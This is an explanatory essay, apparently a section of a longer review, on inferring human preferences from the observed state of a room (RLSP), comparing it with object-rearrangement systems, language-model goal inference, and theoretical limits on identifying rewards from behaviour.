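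On seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples per task, RCE did better than every earlier method tested. It learned to pick an object from a bin and to hammer in a nail, two tasks on which the others made no progress. It also learned from images to reach for an object whose size changed every time, so no example could be matched exactly. All the methods struggled with harder image-based tasks.

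### Why someone has to declare the success

Even labelled examples do not fully determine how good a state is. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid \text{success})}{p_U(s)}\; p_U(\text{success})$$

where $p_U$ describes the user who collected the examples. Suppose eight of her ten examples of a tidy room show things on a high shelf and two show them on a low one, and half her attempts at tidying succeed. If she tried both shelves equally often, the high shelf works 80% of the time and the low shelf 20%. If she used the high shelf for 80% of her attempts, both work half the time. The examples are identical in the two cases.

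RCE normally assumes that the user visited states as often as they occur in the recorded transitions. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail for such shelves. A person tends to use the shelf at eye level and a robot the one near the floor, so the robot would wrongly conclude that high shelves are better. Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a cautious version that assumes the least favourable distribution of user visits, $p_U(s)$, which encourages the robot to reach many of the success examples instead of just the easiest.

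The problem is worse for an unlabelled state. Suppose a program treats Alice's room as a success example. In the recorded transitions, the vase is intact a quarter of the time, there is always dust, and the toy train spends equal time at each of eight positions. Dividing by these frequencies gives a ratio of 4 for the intact vase, 1 for the dust and 8 for the train's position. The program correctly ignores the dust, but it treats the train's chance position as stronger evidence of success than the intact vase.

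With 200 rooms, the train's positions would average out and the vase would still stand out, but averaging cannot remove a difference that all the rooms share. For example, if the robot's records came from a spotless laboratory, dust would count as a mark of success in every home.

A label removes this confusion only if the person applies it to the right states. RCE fails when its examples are complete expert demonstrations, presumably because most states in a demonstration come before success. An untouched room may also be far from what its owner wants, as in Lindner and Shah's example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it.

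### Learning from many arranged rooms

A robot that puts away groceries can infer where they go from what is already on the shelves. Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023), in *ConSOR*, trained a network to complete partly arranged scenes. They generated 7,920 finished scenes from four rules: group objects by type, by shop category or by what one can do with them, or put one of each object in every container. They then removed random objects, and the network learned where these belonged without being told which rule applied.

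ConSOR turns each object into a list of numbers, based on its container and on a public database of word meanings. Training makes the lists more similar for objects that belong together and less similar for the others. A new object goes into the container whose contents have the average list most similar to its own. Even a small detail, such as a spoon lying apart from the bowls and pots, can suggest that the owner sorts by shape and use, not by type.

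ConSOR completed 98% to 100% of new scenes without a mistake, depending on the rule, and 91% to 100% when the scenes contained unfamiliar objects. GPT-3, an early large language model, completed 4% to 41% of the scenes with familiar objects. But the same four rules generated both the training and test scenes, and real people are less consistent.

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) starts from a few placements that a person states in words, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet) and applies it to new objects. Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 written scenarios.

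| What the language model used | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense alone | 45.6% |
| The person's examples | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a human | 97.5% |

Random placement would score roughly 30%, so common sense alone helped only a little. The method that relied on it put all the socks in the drawer, which is sensible but wrong for someone who sorts by colour. On a real robot, the system put away 85% of objects correctly.

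A later comparison used arrangements by real people. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, paid 72 online workers to arrange six sets of objects each, in places such as a pantry or a fridge. Their new system, ContextSortLM, gave a language model five of a worker's arrangements and had it complete the sixth. It placed 59% of objects where the worker had. A variant of TidyBot that used one earlier arrangement scored 44%. ConSOR, which used only the current scene, scored 37%, and 31% in unfamiliar types of environment.

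These scores probably understate how useful the systems are. Some tests began with an empty environment, so ConSOR had no placed objects from which to infer preferences, and many objects have more than one acceptable place. A separate group of 108 people judged the results. Of those who rated environments with several types of surface, 61% thought ContextSortLM matched the worker's preferences perfectly, compared with 38% for grids of identical shelves.

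All these systems need information about which objects are already where their owner wants them. ConSOR receives this information directly, which is reasonable for a bag of new groceries but harder for a living room, where some objects may be out of place. ContextSortLM can treat an accidental placement, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, as a preference, and its designers want it to ignore such outliers.

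Knowing why people put things where they do might help. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons: practical use of space, convenience from habit, keeping related things together and common sense. It builds them into a planner that searches for suitable arrangements. But a mug left in the fridge by mistake fits none of these reasons, and explaining it requires some account of what its owner was doing.

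### Using what a trained model already contains

Before large language models were common, Wichers (2020) looked for human preferences inside a network trained for something else (*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*). In a gridworld, a program earned reward by collecting apples. If it took too many, a simulated human became angry and took some back. The program could scare him off with an electric fence, but activating the fence reduced its reward, so the best strategy was to do so only when he was about to get angry.

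Wichers then trained a small classifier on 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human's preferences were satisfied. The classifier ranked a satisfied case above an unsatisfied one 93% of the time when given the program's internal activations, 80% when given the image of the environment, and 60% when given an autoencoder's features. When losing apples to the human no longer reduced the program's reward, the activations did no better than the image. The program had represented the human's preferences because earning reward required using them to keep him away from the apples.

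Large language models and vision-language models (which also take images) learn from a huge amount of human writing and photography, so they have a much broader source of information about what people want. But they don't reliably use this knowledge to make correct inferences about a particular scene. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, tested four models on 30 images. GPT-4 did best, but the models often failed on complicated situations such as bullying or cheating. Smaller models sometimes inferred the right intention from the wrong visual cues. Thirty images are too few to measure accuracy well, and stronger models have appeared since.

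*MMPB* (2025) tested whether models could use information they had been given about a person's tastes, for instance to predict which activity in a picture that person would enjoy most. Models that were good at general questions about images consistently struggled with these personalized ones. The paper attributes this to a lack of abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for what one sees.

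A model can also misread the scene before it infers anyone's preferences. In *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026), models had to work out the state of a half-built structure. GPT-5 was right 52% of the time unaided and 95% with the design. But the design does not always help. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy with the design fell from 82% to 48% outdoors, where shadows made the software split some parts into several pieces. The builder's goal was already known in these tests. A robot in Alice's room would also have to infer the goal, without a drawing to correct its mistakes.

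*Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) more directly tests whether models can infer what happened in a room. Vision-language models receive ordinary, thermal and ultraviolet images of a scene and describe the action, object and material involved in an earlier event. Some of the tests use scenes recorded 30 seconds after the event. The strongest models could connect traces of heat with materials, but weaker ones struggled. This recovers a recent action, not a preference, and if a vase has stood in a room for years, the warmth left by the person who put it there will be gone when a robot arrives.

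### Language models that compare explanations

Some recent systems use a language model to carry out the steps of inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has the model propose what a person might prefer and predict what she would do under each hypothesis. After she acts, the system raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted her action. Researchers therefore don't have to list the possible preferences themselves, which they had to do for path tracing.

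*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar method to a person and a robot who are building something together but see the target from different sides. For each target the person might be seeing, a language model predicts her actions, and a second step compares the predictions with what she did. This avoids computing an optimal policy for every target, which is one of the most computationally intensive parts of RLSP.

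A language model that skips this comparison can easily choose a goal just because it resembles what was observed. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model read a sequence of moves with lettered blocks and had to choose the most likely goal from a list. It often looked for goals that shared facts with the moves, such as block T standing on block H. This sometimes worked, but in one case the model chose a goal involving blocks M and O, which had little to do with the true one. It also failed when it saw too few of the moves.

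All three of these systems observe actions. To apply the same approach to a single state, a program could prompt a language model to describe the room each possible Alice would leave behind, then compare those descriptions with the real room. The descriptions would be coarse ("the vase is whole, the carpet is worn"), so they wouldn't need to match every light switch. But the probabilities would be the model's rough estimates, and their errors could easily outweigh the small differences in likelihood that the inference depends on.

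### The house of cards

Each approach would miss the evidence in a house of cards. Suppose a tower takes 26 placements, and at each one an indifferent person is equally likely to place the card well or to ruin the tower. She would complete it once in 67 million attempts. A Boltzmann-rational person who values the finished tower at 20 units would complete it 88% of the time, so the tower is very strong evidence that someone wanted it.

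A pack of cards knocked onto the floor also forms a pattern that will practically never recur. But one careless movement can produce it, and nobody could have aimed for that exact pattern, so it is about equally likely whatever the person wanted. Rarity alone therefore doesn't distinguish the tower from the spill, but an account of the past does, because it includes the effort each took.

If RCE received either room as its only success example, the task would be to reach that exact state, so the robot would try to restore the spill just as it would the tower. A person could prevent this by labelling only the tower, but she would first have to notice the tower and tell the robot about it.

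A rearrangement system would probably put the cards in a drawer with the other games. Most rooms contain no card towers, so a system that ignores outliers would ignore the tower, just as it would ignore the mug in the fridge. But the tower may have taken an hour to build, while the mug took a second to misplace, which suggests that someone wanted the tower there.

A large language model would probably get this case right without simulating any placements, because people have written a great deal about how fragile card houses are and how long they take to build. Deep RLSP would probably fail, because a tower takes far more than ten time steps to build and random behaviour would never produce one. For familiar objects, general knowledge seems to be enough, and it is currently much more practical than simulating the past.

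Reading preferences directly from a state is less reliable when few people have described the arrangement. Suppose Alice has taken a clock apart and laid out its screws in the order she removed them. A robot that knows where screws usually go would put them in a jar. A model that has read about repair work might recognise the row's purpose. If it doesn't, it can still work out that it should preserve the row by considering how the screws got there. Dropped screws scatter, and people who are finished with screws don't usually line them up.

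## When does the inferred reward differ from what people want?

Even with unlimited computation and ideal features, RLSP would infer the wrong reward if its assumptions were false. It assumes that Alice acted alone and for a known length of time, that she had finished when the robot arrived, that she chose well apart from random slips, and that the robot knows how her room works.

### Rooms that mislead

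Suppose Alice is moving house tomorrow and her living room is full of boxes. RLSP treats the observed state $s_0$ as the end of her plans, so it can explain the packing only by inferring that she likes boxes. If packing lowers her reward by 2 today and raises it by 5 tomorrow, a Boltzmann-rational Alice would pack 12% of the time if her plans ended today and 95% of the time if she planned through tomorrow. Shah and his colleagues had taken the finite horizon from earlier IRL, where demonstrations do end, and noticed the mistake only when the project was nearly finished. Shah, who gave this example, would correct the error with a policy for Alice that has no fixed end, but the robot would also have to infer that she was about to move.

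A robot that doesn't know dust settles by itself will infer that Alice wanted her vases dusty. It needs a better model of the dynamics, and looking for common patterns instead would not be safe. Shah points out that most cliffs have no warning signs, so a robot that preserved whatever was usual might stop people from putting one up.

Lindner and Shah's example of Bob, who is too busy to clean, violates the assumption that the learner's model includes his other options. Suppose that each evening he can tidy his room (worth 2 to him), work towards a deadline (worth 5) or rest (worth 0). He will tidy on only 5% of evenings, so the room will probably stay messy all week. If the learner's model omits the deadline, the mess implies that Bob chose rest over tidying seven times. With the Gaussian prior from the vase example, the learner then gives tidying a weight of −1.4, although Bob likes a tidy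 room. If the model included the deadline and its value to Bob, the weight would be −0.04, and the learner would correctly infer almost nothing from the mess.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares economic models of sequential choice with IRL and shows that both arrive at the same formula for choice probabilities. IRL explains choices that look random by giving the person a preference for randomising, while the economic models assume that she always takes the best action but knows things the observer does not, such as Bob's deadline. The standard economic model would also misread Bob's room, because it draws these hidden reasons afresh at every step and his deadline lasts all week.

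People also want breathable air, but Shah and colleagues note that the atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so RLSP would infer no preference for oxygen. Shah adds that it might even infer a preference for more carbon dioxide. The error comes from assuming that whatever suits people results from their own efforts, when evolution adapted people to the air. A more accurate simulation of human behaviour would not reveal the preference, so the robot would have to learn it another way, such as by asking. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

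Finally, RLSP assumes that only one person has been acting. Suppose Alice likes the bedroom window open, Bob likes it shut, and each adjusts it when passing. If the robot finds it open, it infers that the household likes fresh air, although the window's position depends only on who came by last. Inferring a separate reward for each person would be more accurate, but the robot can't tell from the window who opened it. Better evidence might not be enough either. According to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), a learner that observes one fixed pair of policies in a two-player game sometimes cannot recover a player's exact reward, and in some cases cannot even find a substitute that would lead to nearly the same strategic behaviour. One person whose preferences change can cause the same problem as two people who disagree, since Alice may have opened the window last night and want it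 shut today.

### Getting the horizon wrong

Shah and colleagues tested what happens when RLSP assumes that Alice acted for longer or shorter than she did. They left her starting state unknown, varied the assumed horizon $T$, and measured how much true reward the robot earned in a fixed time.

Performance fell when $T$ was too short. One or two actions could serve many different goals, so the reward would remain uncertain even if the robot knew what those actions were. When $T$ was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid, because a vase that stays intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice took care not to break it. But the robot became worse at inferring tasks, because if Alice had collected only two apples in 100 steps, she could not have cared about them much.

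A small calculation reproduces this pattern. The first column of weights uses the earlier vase world, with more steps. The second column uses a world where Alice decides at each step whether to pick an apple, each apple counts once, and she has picked two. Both columns use the same Gaussian prior.

| Assumed horizon | Weight on a broken vase | Weight on a picked apple |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | −0.92 | +0.29 |
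| 10 steps | −1.16 | −0.90 |
| 100 steps | −1.17 | −2.95 |

Suppose Alice acted for three steps but the robot assumes a longer horizon. The robot then becomes more careful with vases, which does little harm, but it also infers that she dislikes apples when she likes them.

In the battery room, RLSP performed worse when it assumed a long horizon. The train was still running in $s_0$, so if Alice had been acting for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to insert the battery, and no reward explains that well. At worst, the robot still did about as well as if it had followed only its specified reward. Shah and colleagues do not know whether errors would be as harmless outside gridworlds. People make long plans with many stages, and a robot that considered only the last few stages might infer a bad reward.

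### Several rewards for one behaviour

A learner that knew Alice's complete policy, including the exact probability of every action, still could not determine her reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy over a fixed number of steps:

$$r_t(s,a) = \ln \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

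Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Alice's behaviour determines the logarithm, but $\nu$ can take any value in each state at each time, as long as it is zero at the end. The 7 × 7 grid with one vase has 98 states, so a history of 20 steps leaves 1,960 numbers undetermined.

Alice's choice depends only on how her options compare. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that her behavior stays the same if every action available in a state becomes better by the same amount. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward can also take any value in situations the person never reaches. A better estimator would not help, because the competing rewards produce identical data, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out. Researchers can pick one of these rewards by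 convention, for instance by setting the reward for one action to zero, but the convention provides no evidence that the chosen reward matches what Alice wants.

How much this matters depends on where the robot will use the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if Alice is Boltzmann-rational, all the rewards that fit her policy rank other policies in the same order, provided the environment stays the same. If the dynamics change, the rewards can disagree completely. For example, suppose one candidate reward gives 0 for any coin toss, and another gives +1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails. With a fair coin, a toss is worth 0 on average under either reward, so Alice's behaviour cannot distinguish them. With a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, a toss is worth 20 under the second reward, which could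 outweigh everything else the robot knows about her.

RLSP avoids much of this ambiguity, because most of the alternative rewards are not a weighted sum of its few features.

### What a final state leaves out

An observed state contains much less information than a policy. With five actions in each of the 98 states, Alice's policy consists of 392 independent probabilities per time step, or 7,840 over 20 steps. If the robot could see unlimited copies of her room, each after a separate run of her behaviour, it would learn how often each final state occurs, which is 97 independent numbers. In practice it sees one room, a single draw from that distribution.

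In the battery room, RLSP could not separate a wish for a running train from a wish to be rid of batteries. In a one-step version, Alice either puts the battery in the train or leaves it, and the probability that she puts it in depends only on the sum of two weights, one for the running train and one for being rid of the battery. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3 therefore explain the observation equally well. The Gaussian prior gives each a weight of 0.34, although nothing in the room supports an equal split.

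Observing a different room, such as one with batteries but no train, might help. If Alice has left the batteries alone there, she probably doesn't mind having them. More copies of the same room would not help, because in all of them the battery disappears only when the train gets power. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work which found that observing behaviour in several environments reduces the ambiguity in ordinary IRL.

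### When the model of Alice is wrong

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many rooms the robot visits, because it has to infer both what Alice wants and how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward and $p$ is a *planner* that turns a reward into a policy. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

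In the two-step vase world, a Boltzmann-rational Alice with a weight of −1 on broken vases leaves the vase whole 61% of the time. So does an Alice with a weight of +1 who just as reliably chooses the option she values less. A third Alice might follow the same policy out of habit and not care about vases. The robot would see the same behaviour from all three.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring simple explanations doesn't help identify the right reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a short addition to a computer program, so the explanation that Alice wants vases broken and always fails is nearly as simple as the explanation that she wants them whole and succeeds. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as a reward of 1 for whatever she does. A realistic account of human biases is complex, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

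If the robot makes no assumptions about Alice's planner, then for any policy it follows, some reward compatible with her behaviour makes its regret (the reward lost by not acting optimally) at least half of the worst possible. The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. Even so, the robot does seem to need assumptions about human rationality that observation cannot supply. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they presumably share such assumptions.

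RLSP assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, which rules out the possibility that she always fails to get what she wants. But this assumption allows only for random mistakes, and many human mistakes are systematic. If Alice keeps forgetting to water a plant, RLSP will infer that she doesn't want it to live.

Skalse and Abate calculate which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. With RLSP's model, it is harmless to misjudge how random Alice's choices are, because this only scales all the inferred weights by the same factor. Any other kind of error can make the inferred reward rank some policies wrongly. To measure the damage from small errors, they define a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1 and is small exactly when optimising one reward instead of the other loses little value. Any error in the dynamics or in how much Alice discounts the future, however slight, can lead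 to a distance of about 0.5 or more. The coin example shows why, because the large rewards that cancelled at 50% no longer cancel at 51%.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and few people care that much about coin tosses. A short list of sensible features would exclude many of the worst rewards. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models improved. Their theorems make it hard to guarantee that an inferred reward is accurate, but they do not show that it will usually be badly wrong.

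### Instructions that ask for change

Even a correct inferred reward can conflict with what Alice tells the robot to do. The inferred reward usually favours $s_0$, but she probably instructs the robot because she wants something to change.

In the main tests, Shah and colleagues added the two rewards:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ contains the weights in the instruction and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. The researchers tuned $\lambda$ for RLSP and for the methods they compared it with. A real user could not easily tune $\lambda$, because judging the resulting behaviour requires knowing the true reward.

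A Bayesian alternative centres the Gaussian prior on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ instead of zero and uses RLSP's result directly as the final reward. This is less principled than it looks, because the prior implies that Alice's own reward probably resembles her instruction. If it did, she would already have made the change herself.

The additive and Bayesian methods can lead to opposite actions. Suppose Alice wants pieces for a mosaic and gives the robot a weight of +1 for breaking the vase. In the two-step vase world, RLSP infers a weight of −0.73 from the intact vase, so with $\lambda = 1$ the additive method gives +0.27 and the robot breaks the vase. The Bayesian method gives −0.15, so the robot does not break it.

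Shah and colleagues compared the methods in the vase, train and battery gridworlds while varying the width of the prior, which controls the balance between the two rewards. (In the apple gridworld the instruction is zero, so the methods are identical.) The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that the additive method was slightly more robust. The additive method also works when the two rewards use different features. But none of these gridworlds had an instruction as directly opposed to $s_0$ as the one about the mosaic.

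Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into Alice's task, such as walking to the black door, and the conditions she kept to while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot would add only the conditions to its instructions. To find the split, it could treat the room as the work of several people with different tasks but the same conditions, so having many people in a house would help. The split would also address the risk that the robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. Alternatively, the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask what she wants.

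The scheme of Jeon and colleagues treats the instruction and the room as choices that depend on the same reward, so the robot could multiply their probabilities. The robot would still need a model of why Alice gave the instruction. If she mentions only what she wants changed, her silence about the vase is weak evidence that she would accept a broken one, and an explicit request to break it should count for more than the fact that it has survived so far.

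A reader asked Shah in 2019 about combining RLSP with inverse reward design, which treats a specified reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. Shah thought the methods fitted together well because inverse reward design could produce a range of plausible rewards during training, and RLSP could use this range as its prior when the robot entered a real home. But the combination was hard to test because the test environments for inverse reward design did not contain the effects of anyone's past behaviour.

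### Objections and replies

The same reader asked whether it would be better to record many people's behaviour for months or years and apply IRL to the recordings. Shah agreed that a year of recordings should do better than RLSP with a horizon of a year, because it contains far more data. The reader pointed out that extending RLSP's horizon might take little extra effort, while each extra year of recording is expensive and adds less than the one before. Shah still expected IRL on the recordings to do better. He thought RLSP's reward might be safer to maximise because RLSP favours the present state, but he also expected slight errors in the dynamics, features or available actions to damage RLSP more than IRL on recordings. He thought both would give bad results.

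Since then, IRL has worked at large scale in at least one application. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward with 360 million parameters, and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of IRL. This supports Shah's expectation about data, although choosing a route is a much narrower problem than looking after a home. Skalse and Abate's results give some reason to doubt that recordings are much less fragile, because their worst cases apply even to a learner with unlimited data about a person's behaviour. Learning from recordings also still requires assumptions about how rational people are.

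Another reader doubted that the robot needed to simulate the past. The reader argued that most accidents make an orderly home less orderly, so a robot could avoid damage by considering how hard each change would be to undo. It would walk around a valuable vase but take less care around a cheap plastic one with an identical replacement in the storeroom. Shah replied that nearly everything people want done is also irreversible, so such a robot would do very little. The reader had already acknowledged that an object can have sentimental value, and that discovering this might require looking quite far into the past. Shah cared more about the claim that the state contains information about preferences than about extracting it by simulation or any other particular method.

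Readers also asked how RLSP would prevent a catastrophe, since that is the main purpose of penalties on an AI system's impact. Shah answered that it was not meant to. He wanted such penalties to prevent every catastrophe, still let the system do what people want, and not depend on human values, but he doubted that any penalty could do all three. RLSP depends on human values so that the system can do more of what people want. As for preventing catastrophes, he suggested only that RLSP might become part of a system that follows human norms, and he admitted that it solves none of the theoretical problems with building one.

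Shah did not intend the inferred reward to be a robot's complete objective. He argued that without a good model of human mistakes, a robot that maximised this reward could not do better than people do, and would mostly leave things as they are.
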